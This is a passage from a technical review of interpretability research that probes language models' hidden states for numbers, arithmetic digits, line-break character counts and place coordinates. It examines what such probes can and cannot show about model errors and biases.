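The comparison probe had advantages over the models. It was trained on 8,000 labelled questions, while each model's prompt contained only one solved example. The probe also read hidden states from questions without that example, so these were not the states that led to the wrong answers. And a linear probe can do the comparison itself. If the last token's state held only the logarithms of both numbers, the probe could subtract one from the other with weights of 1 and −1, even if the model never did.

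There is some evidence against this last possibility. When Yuchi and colleagues compared the readings of their size probes, accuracy fell once the two numbers were within a factor of two, and dropped to chance when they were within about 15 percent of each other. In four of the seven models, the comparison probe did much better on close pairs, so those models had probably already compared the numbers. In the other three, it did about as well as a probe for the logarithm of the ratio, so the probe may have done the subtraction.

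Probes with a median error of 2.3 percent can still fail on numbers 15 percent apart, because the median doesn't show how large the errors are in the worse half of the readings. Over numbers of two to nine digits, an R² of 0.998 allows a root-mean-square error of about 27 percent. The 2.3 percent is also unsigned, so a reading that is too high counts the same as one that is too low by the same factor, and the figure would not reveal a consistent difference between the notations.

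### A ranking hidden by a threshold

A newer experiment shows how a model can give the same answer every time while ranking the cases well. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small models whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Qwen3-0.6B answered yes to all 1,200 questions, half of which had a false conclusion. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid case scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

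Villuri and colleagues then took the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens just before it answers, and subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes". They called the result the margin. It had an AUC of 0.887 with no probe and no training. The model still said yes every time because the margin was always positive, on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Subtracting one fitted constant from the margin raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Adding four solved examples to the prompt moved the average margin almost exactly to zero, raised accuracy to 82 percent, and left the ranking of the questions largely unchanged.

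This is a uniform bias, but it affects the decision and leaves the model's assessment of each conclusion mostly intact. Llama-2 and Mistral's tendency to answer with the second number may have the same cause. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to each of the two numbers as a complete answer would test this. If the model favors the second number more strongly when it is larger, the ranking has reached the output, but a constant preference for the second position is masking it. If the strength of that preference does not depend on the numbers, but a probe still ranks them correctly, the later layers are not using the information the probe reads.

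In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's, so nearly everything the probe could decode had reached the output. Villuri and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports hidden knowledge also report the margin. They also checked that their method can return a null result. When Qwen3-0.6B had to work out where an ant ends up after four to six moves on a grid, neither the probe (0.58) nor the margin (0.54) did much better than chance.

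### Poor transfer between notations

Two other results from Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the problem may lie in the representation. One is the transfer test described in the first section, in which size probes fitted on one notation did poorly on the other (R² of 0.56 and 0.34).

A constant bias in one notation can't account for these figures. Yuchi and colleagues treat R² as the squared correlation, and on a logarithmic scale, reading every number too high by the same factor leaves the correlation at 1. If they had used the formula based on squared residuals, the bias would have to be a factor of about 34 to lower R² to 0.56, and about 75 to lower it to 0.34. The frozen probes' errors must therefore vary from number to number.

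Yuchi and colleagues suspect surplus weights, but the way the numbers are written is another possible explanation. When a tokenizer splits numerals into digits, a longer numeral in ordinary notation means a larger number, so a probe fitted on such numerals may learn to rely on length. In scientific notation, 5.7 × 10² and 5.7 × 10⁸ are equally long, so that probe would fail to tell them apart even if the model represented both sizes perfectly.

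The sizes may also become readable at different layers. For scientific notation, the best probes were near the top of the network, and Yuchi and colleagues suggest that such representations arrive too late for the model to use them when it compares numbers. That would be a problem with the representation, but not a bias, because the model would eventually have the correct size.

The other result fits this idea. Although probes on the first three layers still performed poorly, their average performance correlated strongly with the accuracy of the models' answers. Models that formed a usable representation early tended to answer better. But the correlation comes from only seven models, five of which scored below 58 percent. The other two, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, are both from the Qwen family, so something else about that family could explain their early representations and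 their answers.

### Training the model and the probe together

To test whether better representations cause better answers, Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a narrow task) in two ways. The first used the usual objective of producing the correct answer. The second added a penalty to that objective whenever a comparison probe attached near the top of the network was wrong. Training adjusted the model and the probe together, so it could reduce the penalty by changing the model's hidden states.

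Average accuracy rose from 57.33 percent to 91.61 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 94.83 percent with the added penalty. The penalty removed a little over a third of the errors left by ordinary fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from 84.06 to 95.19 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got about 10 fewer questions right out of 1,600.

The large gain from ordinary fine-tuning fits the view that the models mostly had to learn to use what they already represented, although fine-tuning can also change the representations. The further 3.22 points are harder to interpret. The probe's label, which of the two numbers is larger, is also the correct answer to the question, so the penalty gave the model extra training on the task being tested. Yuchi and colleagues also tried a penalty on the size probes, which tests more directly whether wrong sizes cause wrong answers, and found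 no improvement. They presume this is because the sizes were already very accurate on these questions.

They acknowledge that they never changed the representations while the model was answering, so their truth-labelled probes show only that correct information is available. Comparing such a probe with an output-labelled one gives more detail about the error.

### Two probes on one sum

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* makes this comparison for sums of two three-digit numbers. The researchers used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that writes its answers one digit at a time. From the model's hidden state at the equals sign, just before the first digit, they trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum and another to predict the first digit of the model's answer. Gemma gets more than 98 percent of these sums right, so they selected 800 sums, about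 half of which it had answered wrong. All but one of the 3,329 errors they found in about 320,000 sums involved the hundreds digit.

In the last few layers, the best output-labelled probes were right about 92 percent of the time and the best truth-labelled probes more than 90 percent. A probe that copied the model's answer could get only 50 percent of the correct digits, so a truth-labelled probe that reaches 90 percent must be right on at least 80 percent of the sums that the model gets wrong. A plain linear probe failed at both tasks, as expected if the digits lie on a circle.

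The researchers also considered whether the truth-labelled probe was doing the addition itself. At layer 5, small neural networks could read the digits of both original numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy, but probes could not yet read the sum. A probe that could add should have succeeded at that layer. The researchers therefore suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information that the model has already computed about the result. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on another task, where a final-layer probe recovered the correct value on 73.9 percent of the trials the model had answered wrongly.

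Suppose a model is about to answer 452 + 341 with 893 instead of the correct 793. The truth-labelled probe reads the hundreds digit as 7, and the output-labelled probe reads it as 8. This difference suggests, before the model has written anything, that its answer will be 100 too high.

Let t be the correct result and m the model's result, and let e_T and e_O be the errors of the truth-labelled and output-labelled probes. Then

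gap = (m + e_O) − (t + e_T) = (m − t) + (e_O − e_T)

The term m − t is the model's own error. If the two probes' errors have the same average, the average gap between the probes over many sums equals the average of m − t, which is the bias in the answers the model is about to give. Least squares guarantees this on the fitting data for linear probes that predict whole numbers, because each probe's residuals there average zero. If both probes use the same hidden states, their gap is exactly what a third probe trained to predict m − t directly would return.

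On the fitting data, the average gap adds no information, because the researcher could have subtracted t from m without a probe. It is useful on new questions whose correct answers nobody has worked out, provided that the probes transfer. Like any least-squares prediction, the gap on a single question shrinks towards the average, so it will tend to understate large errors.

The average gap also depends on which sums are used. If all of Gemma's wrong answers were 100 too high, the average gap would be +50 on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but only about +1 on ordinary sums, of which the model gets about 1 percent wrong. On sums that the model gets right, m equals t, so any average gap comes from the probes, and the researcher can subtract it from the gap on the other sums.

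### Detecting errors in worked solutions

If the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* used this rule as an error detector and also trained a small neural network to predict directly whether the model's answer would be right. Most of the detectors were more than 90 percent accurate on the balanced sums, and some came close to 95 percent.

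The researchers then applied the detectors, without retraining, to word problems that Gemma solved in steps, writing each step as an equation. The detectors were about 85 percent accurate, close to detectors trained on the worked solutions. For solutions in ordinary prose, the best detector reached 72 percent. The truth-labelled probes lost more accuracy on prose than the output-labelled ones. The best truth-labelled probe reached 69 percent, compared with 87 percent for the best output-labelled probe. When the two disagree on ordinary prose, the cause would therefore often be an error by the truth-labelled probe rather than by the model.

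These figures depend on datasets in which wrong answers are common. Suppose a detector is right 90 percent of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, and someone runs it on 10,000 ordinary three-digit sums. It would catch about 94 of the 104 wrong answers but also flag about 990 correct ones.

It is also unclear whether the detector picks up a conflict between two results or only recognises hard sums. In 452 + 341, the last two digits of the numbers add up to 93, just short of a carry, and a detector could learn that the model is more likely to get such sums wrong. In a separate experiment where models wrote their own conclusions, Villuri and colleagues found that a few simple measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises, predicted correctness on new problems better than any probe on the hidden state before the answer. A detector for sums needs the same comparison, against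 a predictor given only the two numbers.

When the detector flagged a step, the researchers asked Gemma to redo it. The best prompt wording corrected 11.8 percent of the 178 real errors and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. Most of the errors remained on the second attempt, which would be less likely if they were random slips. But the wrong answer was still in Gemma's context, so the model may have copied it.

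### Errors near a carry

Regular errors can also arise without bias. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. They fitted several probes to the last layer's hidden state just before the model wrote the fifth digit of the answer. One probe predicted the correct digit with 94.85 percent accuracy, another predicted the model's own digit with 98.81 percent accuracy, and a third predicted with 82.41 percent accuracy whether the two would match.

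The model writes the highest digits first, so it has to estimate what the columns to the right will carry over. In 123 + 392 + 136, the last two digits of the three numbers add up to 151, which is 1.51 hundreds. The carry into the hundreds column is the whole part of that, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the full quantity, Φ = 1.51, with some random noise, and then rounds down. An error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number:

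P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Here δ is the fractional part of Φ, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Wen and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.05. With Φ = 1.51 the model should almost never make an error, while with Φ = 1.02 it should miss the carry about a third of the time. The errors did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number, and the formula accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the error rate.

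On this account, the model's answers are too low when Φ is just above a whole number and too high when Φ is just below one. A researcher who tested only one of these two kinds of sum would find a consistent error, even though the error comes from noise that averages zero. Over a wide range of sums, the errors should roughly cancel, and so should the gap between the two probes.

A bias in the estimate of Φ would make errors more common on one side of a whole number than on the other. Without bias, Φ values 0.02 above and 0.02 below a whole number both lead to errors about 34 percent of the time. If the model overestimated Φ by 0.03 on average, the error rate would be about 58 percent at 0.02 below the whole number and 16 percent at 0.02 above. Counting the errors on each side would be an easy test for bias. Wen and colleagues instead assumed zero bias in their formula and fitted only σ, so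 we can't tell from their curve whether the estimate has a small bias.

### Probes of a model's forecasts

Unlike sums, forecasts often have no correct answer to check against, so the natural label is the model's own output. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and had it continue the series 100 times, sampling digits from its probabilities. They computed the mean and median of these samples and also recorded the greedy output, the number the model produces by always taking the most likely next token. They then trained probes to predict all three from the hidden states at the end of the series, before the model writes any digit.

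Because the forecasts varied widely in size, each probe had two parts. One part chose the order of magnitude and was right more than 90 percent of the time. The other predicted the value within that order. On series with values between −1 and 1, the probes predicted the mean and the median with a mean squared error of 0.006 and the greedy output with an error of 0.015. Using the average of the series as the prediction gave errors of 0.035 for the mean and 0.065 for the greedy output.

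Piskorz and colleagues also compared the probes and the model with the true next value.

| Forecast | Mean squared error of the model | Mean squared error of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0555 | 0.0562 |
| Median | 0.0553 | 0.0561 |
| Greedy output | 0.0668 | 0.0652 |

The probe for the mean was much closer to the model's forecast than to the true value, so it had learned to reproduce most of the model's errors, as an output-labelled probe should. If its deviations from the model had been unrelated to the model's errors, its own error would have been about 0.0615, the sum of the model's error (0.0555) and the probe's deviation from the model (0.006). Its actual error was 0.0562, which means that its deviations were slightly towards the true value and it left out about 5 percent of the model's error. For the greedy output, the figure is about 12 percent. Shrinkage probably explains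 this, and a researcher who used these probes to measure bias would slightly underestimate it.

Squared errors do not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average, and some of the error was unavoidable because the series contained random noise. Measuring bias would require averaging the signed errors, and the result could depend on which output counts as the model's forecast. Suppose that out of 100 samples, 40 are 35, 30 are 45 and 30 are 55. The mean is 44 and the median is 45, but the greedy output is 35, because 3 is the most likely first digit. If the true value is 44, the mean has no error and the greedy output is 9 too low.

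A researcher can always check an output-labelled probe in a new setting by running the model. Piskorz and colleagues also trained probes to predict ranges that should contain 90 percent of the model's samples. Probes trained on artificial series predicted these ranges well for other artificial series, but on real data their ranges contained only 67.7 percent of the samples. Detecting this failure required only the model's own samples. If a truth-labelled probe gives inaccurate readings in a new setting, the error could be in the probe or in the model's representation.

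### When an earlier state is already wrong

An output-labelled probe can't show where an error began. In the invented sum, the model is about to write 893 for 452 + 341. It may have read 341 as 441, carried a hundred it shouldn't have, or computed 793 correctly and then changed the digit in the last layers. The output-labelled probe gives 8 in all three cases. The truth-labelled probe may well give 7 in all three, if enough traces of the original numbers or the correct sum survive in the hidden state.

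Comparing the probes across layers gives some evidence about where the errors arise. If Gemma usually computed the correct sum and corrupted it later, the correct digit should become readable some layers before the digit the model outputs. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, the accuracy of both probes rose at similar depths and levelled off together, which gives no sign of such a delay. The operand probes at layer 5 could test whether Gemma misreads the operands, but the published accuracies do not separate the sums it gets wrong from those it gets right.

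Wen and colleagues came closest to locating the error by splitting each digit into the total of its own column and the carry from the right. They fitted one probe to each part, and adding the two readings gave the correct digit 86.7 percent of the time. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0 percent, while replacing the column reading with the true total raised it only to 90.5 percent. The probes therefore read the carry less accurately than the column total, which is consistent with an error that begins before the model chooses its digit.

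Their intervention supports this only weakly. They shifted the last layer's hidden state along the direction from one carry to the next, and the model's digit changed, with smaller shifts needed for sums near a carry boundary. But at the last layer, shifting along a direction that separates states leading to a 4 from states leading to a 5 will change the answer almost regardless of what the model computed earlier. A similar shift in a middle layer, before the output digit is determined, would better test whether the model uses the carry estimate that the probe reads.

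## Counting characters in a line of text

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, decides when to break a line. They followed a magnitude from the input to the line-break decision. In the experiments on sums, researchers could read the correct digit and the model's digit but could not follow the calculation that led from one to the other. Gurnee and colleagues also found a two-character string that seems to make the model miscount.

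Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines with a fixed maximum width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only tokens, which don't come with character counts. In the study's main example, the maximum width is 50 characters, and the current line is 42 characters long after the word "called". The next word, "aluminum.", takes up 10 characters including the space before it. Only 8 are left, so the model should start a new line.

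To predict a line break, the model has to estimate the number of characters since the last break (the character count), the line width, the characters remaining and the length of the next word. It must infer the width from earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

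### Four readings of the count

A linear probe on the hidden state after the second layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. If each line width supplied the same amount of text, this R² corresponds to a typical error of about 4 characters. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 logistic probes, which together give a probability for each count from 1 to 150. These probes had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters.

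An error of 5 characters matters here because "aluminum." is only 2 characters too long for the line. But neither figure would show a consistent bias, whether it affected all lines or only some kinds.

The third reading came from a method that splits hidden states into many features without using labels. Each feature is a direction that is active on only some inputs. Ten of these features tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so two were usually active at once. The ranges widened as the count grew, which resembles the compression of large numbers described earlier.

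Finally, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count and used PCA to find the main directions of variation among the 150 averages. Six directions accounted for 95 percent of the variation. The averages form a twisting curve in these six directions, and the curve looks like a helix in the first three. The 95 percent figure doesn't measure how far individual hidden states lie from the curve, because it was calculated from the averages.

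States for neighbouring counts are similar, and the similarity falls as the counts move apart, then rises slightly again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and show that it follows from packing many values into a few dimensions. A logistic probe for a count of 40 may therefore respond weakly to a much longer line, which is not evidence that the model confuses the two lengths.

### Why a high R² does not imply a straight line

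A linear probe with an R² of 0.985 seems to suggest that the counts lie along a straight line. They needn't. Suppose that a hidden state stores counts from 0 to 150 evenly spaced around half a circle, with no noise:

h = (cos(πx/150), sin(πx/150))

If all counts are equally common, the best linear probe is

prediction = 75 − 60.8 · cos(πx/150)

and its R² is 96/π⁴, or 0.9855. The match with Haiku's figure is a coincidence, since Haiku's curve is more complicated and its states are noisy. But the example shows that a strongly curved code can produce a score this high.

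The probe would still make systematic errors of its own, as a linear probe does with the digit circles. It would estimate a count of 0 as 14, 37.5 as 32 and 150 as 136, although the state determines every count exactly.

This also affects how a researcher should look for a shift in the count. A linear probe measures movement in one direction, but a state can move in that direction either along the curve or off it. In one of their descriptions, Gurnee and colleagues take the model's estimate to be the point on the curve nearest the state. That reading is probably safer for measuring bias, although it still relies on the true counts to label the points.

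### Probing for the wrong quantity

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They write that, in hindsight, they were training probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. In the "aluminum" example, one such mixture might be the fraction of the line already used, 42/50 or 0.84. Haiku represents the 42 and the 50 separately, so a probe for 0.84 could do badly even if Haiku represented both numbers accurately.

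They also probed at the wrong tokens. The model represents line width mainly at the newline tokens, where a line has just ended, so a probe at an ordinary word would miss it. They began with one-dimensional linear probes, which are poorly suited to a curved representation. They knew what to probe for only after the automatically discovered features revealed separate families of features for count and width.

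### From tokens to characters

The counting happens mostly in attention heads in the first two layers. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

At the start of a line, each counting head attends only to the previous newline. It does this for a certain number of tokens, s, which differs from head to head. The head then spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of r. Gurnee and colleagues found that the heads turn this pattern into a rough estimate by multiplying tokens by an average length of about 4 characters:

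while attending to the newline: about 4 · s characters

when no attention goes to the newline: about 4 · (s + r) characters

One head, for example, attends to the newline for about the first 4 tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over the previous 4 to 8 tokens. By itself, it can roughly distinguish the beginning of a line from a point 10 tokens in. It then adjusts its estimate up or down depending on whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

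Because the heads switch at different points, their sum is much more precise than any single head. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads refine the first layer's estimate.

### A line of unusually long words

This mechanism could produce a systematic error. If the model adjusts incompletely for token length, it will underestimate the character count of lines made of long tokens and overestimate that of lines made of short ones. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they do not report probe errors by token length.

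Let n be the number of tokens, x the true character count and c the share of the necessary correction that the heads make. A simplified version of their combined estimate is

estimate = 4n + c · (x − 4n)

With c = 1 the estimate is exact. Suppose instead that c is 0.75, an invented figure. Three lines of 56 characters would then give these estimates:

| Tokens in the line | 4 × number of tokens | Corrected estimate |
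|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens of 8 characters | 28 | 49 |
| 14 tokens of 4 characters | 56 | 56 |
| 28 tokens of 2 characters | 112 | 70 |

If the line width is 60, the first line has room for 4 more characters, but the model would act as if there were room for 11. It would add another 8-character token, making the line 64 characters long.

The error might not show up in the model's behaviour if the earlier lines also consisted of long tokens. Haiku seems to measure line width with a similar counting method, so it would underestimate the width too. For a full line of 60 characters in 8-character tokens, it would estimate 52.5. Subtracting the estimated count of 49 leaves 3.5, close to the true 4. A researcher would have to use ordinary words in the earlier lines and long ones only in the last to expose the bias.

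The real bias, if there is one, could also be upward. Most of the counting heads attend more strongly to longer tokens. In a line that mixes long and short tokens, this could make the model overestimate the average token length and therefore the character count.

A researcher could test for this directly by fitting a probe on ordinary lines, freezing it, and applying it to pairs of lines that have the same true character count and the same last few words, but longer or shorter tokens before them. The last words need to match because the hidden state also encodes the length of the current token, which the probe might pick up. Part of the 5-character error that Gurnee and colleagues attribute to noise could be this kind of bias.

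### Comparing the count with the width

To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the character count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this by rotating one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads attend strongly to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full, whether the width is 50 or 120 characters.

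This would not work if the counts lay along a straight line. Attention heads compare two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. If count and width were each a single number, the result would grow with both and would not peak near the end of the line of text. The curve also lets the model distinguish 150 values without making the vectors for large counts very long.

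One of these boundary heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model combines several heads that respond at different distances from the end of the line. Near the end of the network, it represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary identified where a line break was needed with an AUC of 0.91. Some of the remaining error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

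A boundary head uses a small offset between count and width to detect that the end of the line is near, and other heads use different offsets. A researcher who compared count and width only after the head had rotated them would find that a count of 42 matched a slightly larger width, and could mistake this offset for evidence that the model had counted too few characters.

### Removing and replacing the count

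Gurnee and colleagues ran two tests of whether the model uses the curve. In the first, they zeroed the hidden state's component in the count directions at one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline and barely affected them elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed an equal number of random directions.

The second test changed the count without removing it. At the end of the "aluminum" line, they subtracted the average state for the true count of 42 and added the average state for another count, c:

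new state = old state − average for 42 + average for c

They did this at three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, "also" and "called", keeping the count at "also" 6 characters lower so the two stayed consistent. Changing only the six directions of the curve changed whether the model predicted a line break. This is considerably stronger evidence that the model uses the count than the probes' R² is.

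The same procedure could measure a bias. With a width of 50 and a next word of 10 characters, the model should start to prefer a line break once the count exceeds 40. If it switched at 37, either the count would be too high relative to the width or the model would be overestimating the next word's length. Repeating the test with next words of different lengths would help distinguish these explanations. Gurnee and colleagues used the procedure to show that the model relies on the count, not to look for such an offset.

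A bias that affected count and width equally would still be hard to find this way. If the model overestimated both the 42 and the 50 by 20 percent, the error would show only when the model compared the remaining space with the length of the next word. The 8 remaining characters would count as 9.6, still less than the 10 required for the next word, so the model would make the right decision.

### Inserting "@@"

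Gurnee and colleagues then used their findings about the counting heads to construct what they call a visual illusion. They looked for other uses of these heads and found one in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. Diffs use the string "@@" as a delimiter, so it can make sense to start counting after it. In diffs, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" instead.

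They inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" passage, where it has no such function, without changing the line length. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. In the original passage, the model had given the newline a probability of 0.79.

Any stray characters might confuse a model, so the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions, half of them a repeated character. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and the newline usually remained the most likely next token. Repeated characters did not clearly lower it more than mixed ones. The few strings that had a large effect were mostly delimiters or other strings from code, such as ">>", "}}" and "@@". The more a string diverted the counting heads, the more it tended to change the newline prediction.

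This pattern makes a general reaction to odd text unlikely, but it doesn't show which quantity changed. The model could have restarted the count for the current line, or it could have measured an earlier line from "@@" and inferred the wrong width. The second explanation is worth considering because the diverted heads attend from newline tokens, where the model represents line width. Underestimating the width could also suppress the line break, since the boundary heads respond when the count is just below the width, and a count of 42 would already be well past the estimated width.

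In a more direct test, the model had to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. The illusion also occurred here, regardless of the order of the options. It depended on how much text followed "@@". When that text was longer than the other option, the model chose the other option as shorter. This is what we would expect if the model restarted its count at "@@". Suppose that a line containing "@@" has 60 characters and the other line has 30. If 20 characters follow "@@", the first line should seem shorter, but if 40 do, the second should.

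The answer depends on the text after "@@", which is the best evidence that the insertion changes an estimate of length, because general confusion would not explain it. But Gurnee and colleagues don't report how often the insertion works over a large set of questions. The model may also treat "@@" as the start of the text it should compare. In that case it would be measuring a different piece of text correctly, and the illusion might not be a case of reliable misrepresentation.

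### The measurement that is missing

No version of the study reports what the count probes read after "@@" is inserted. Gurnee and colleagues show that the insertion shifts attention and changes the output, and they infer that it also changes the estimate of length. The inference is reasonable given how well they understand the attention heads, but this is the one place where a probe could have recorded a biased magnitude as it occurred.

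The measurement would need frozen probes, fitted on wrapped prose that contains no "@@" or similar strings. A researcher would apply them to passages with "@@" and to the same passages with a harmless pair of characters in its place. Let x be the true count and p the count at which "@@" ends. If the model restarts its count completely or in part, the probe should return about

reading = x − a · p

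where a is 1 for a complete restart and 0 for none. With "@@" ending at character 20, a true count of 42 would read as 22 after a complete restart and as 32 if a were 0.5. The probes' typical error of 5 characters is large compared with some of these shifts, so the researcher would need to average over many passages.

Moving "@@" along the line would help distinguish a restarted character count from leakage. If the probe merely reacts to the presence of "@@" in the hidden state, its reading should shift by about the same amount wherever the string appears, whereas a restart should produce a shift that grows with p. Applying the line-width probes at the newline tokens would provide another test. If "@@" ends at character 20 of an earlier 50-character line and the model measures from there, the width should read as about 30.

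If the count did shift, the substitution test could show whether the shift caused the wrong prediction. The researcher would subtract the average state for the count that the probe reads, such as 22, and add the average state for 42. If the newline probability rose back to near 0.79, that would mean the wrong count had caused most of the disruption. If it stayed low, "@@" would be affecting the prediction in some other way. The researcher could then refit the probe to check whether the altered state still contained the correct count of 42.

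### The same count in open models

Outside researchers can't examine Haiku's hidden states. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated part of the study on models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, fitted linear probes at each layer and looked for the curve. They also measured how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged.

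| Model | Best layer for the probe | R² | Variation of the averages in three directions | Newlines predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12.3–19.7% across sizes |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | 63.9–75.1% across sizes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | not given |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
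| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |

The curve appears in most of these models, but the count is much harder to read than in Haiku. With counts spread evenly up to 150, an R² of 0.868 leaves a typical error of about 16 characters, and 0.791 leaves about 20. The best layers also come later than in Haiku, and three directions are usually enough, whereas Haiku needed six. The two studies used different models, texts and line widths, so it isn't clear which of these explains the differences.

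The probe's R² is a poor guide to how well a model breaks lines. It is slightly higher for Pythia-160m than for Pythia-410m, which predicts far more of the newlines. Gemma-3-4B has one of the lowest R² values, yet every model in its family predicts at least 63.9 percent of the newlines. Either the linear probe misses much of what Gemma-3-4B represents about the count, or the model needs only a rough estimate to predict newlines. The accuracy measure doesn't rule out the second explanation, because it doesn't penalise a model for predicting newlines where none belong.

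Model size alone doesn't explain the behaviour either. GPT-2 XL predicts only 19.7 percent of the newlines, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicts 63.8 percent. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training text matters more, particularly how much of it is wrapped. They also found individual features that respond most strongly at a particular count, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often didn't mention their connection with counting.

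The shape of the curve may partly reflect the researchers' choice of line width. The web version published by the researchers' company, T-Tech, reports that the curve completes one turn about every 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which is close to the 150-character line width. PCA tends to turn any smooth, ordered set of points into waves that fit the range of the data. Wrapping the same text at 100 characters would show whether the turn shortens with the lines.

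Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on the models, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Their probe, also at layer 5, reached an R² of 0.86 on counts from 20 to 150. Removing the curve's three main directions sharply increased the model's line-breaking error, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. This supports the finding from Haiku that the model uses the count.

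An inaccurate count may not cause most of the mistakes. On widths of up to 300 characters, Llama's line breaks missed the target by 13.5 characters on average. Todd and colleagues trained the model to move its layer 5 states closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct output, and the average error fell to 7.3 characters. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the training had evidently changed something else that mattered more.

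The inference of line width is a likely candidate for the source of Llama's errors. Its average error was 32.9 characters when it had seen only one to three earlier lines. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task reduced this to 6.8 but barely changed how closely the states followed the helix. Llama's first line break came too early in 33.9 percent of cases, but this share alone doesn't show an overall bias, because the remaining cases include both correct breaks and breaks that came too late.

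In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a similar mechanism in the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Three attention heads track how much remains when the model writes a sentence of a given number of words. The same heads help it predict where a string of random characters will end after it has seen other strings of the same length. Their vectors for position and target length lie on matching curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku.

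Dunefsky and colleagues also gave the model a false target length. They showed it two strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the hidden states at the closing delimiters with states from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that a third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as if it had been given the short strings. Unlike in the "@@" experiment, the researchers knew which length they had inserted and could check the output against it.

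Dunefsky and colleagues matched the heads' vectors for strings of different lengths with those for sentences with different numbers of words. In the best matches, the number of characters was roughly proportional to the number of words. A probe fitted on sentence lengths and then frozen could therefore misread every string's length by roughly the same factor. This would look like a uniform bias, even though the model had only used the same scale for words and characters.

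## Places, dates and other facts about the world

A numeral or a line of text contains everything a model needs to get the quantity right, but to answer "How far north is Rome?" the model has to recall Rome's latitude, 41.9 degrees, from training. It may have learned the wrong latitude for Rome and the right one for Paris. A model can therefore be wrong about a particular thing, or a whole class of things, without misreading any text.

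Shared place names can also cause probe errors. Spain, Argentina and the Philippines all have towns called San Fernando. If the hidden state reflects all three, a linear probe may return something like their average latitude, which is near the equator, even if the model doesn't place any San Fernando there.

### Six datasets of names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran names of places, people and works through Llama-2 models and saved the hidden state at the last token of each name. They fitted ridge-regression probes to predict coordinates or dates from these states.

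| Names | Number | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Proximity error, 70B | Same, region or period held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
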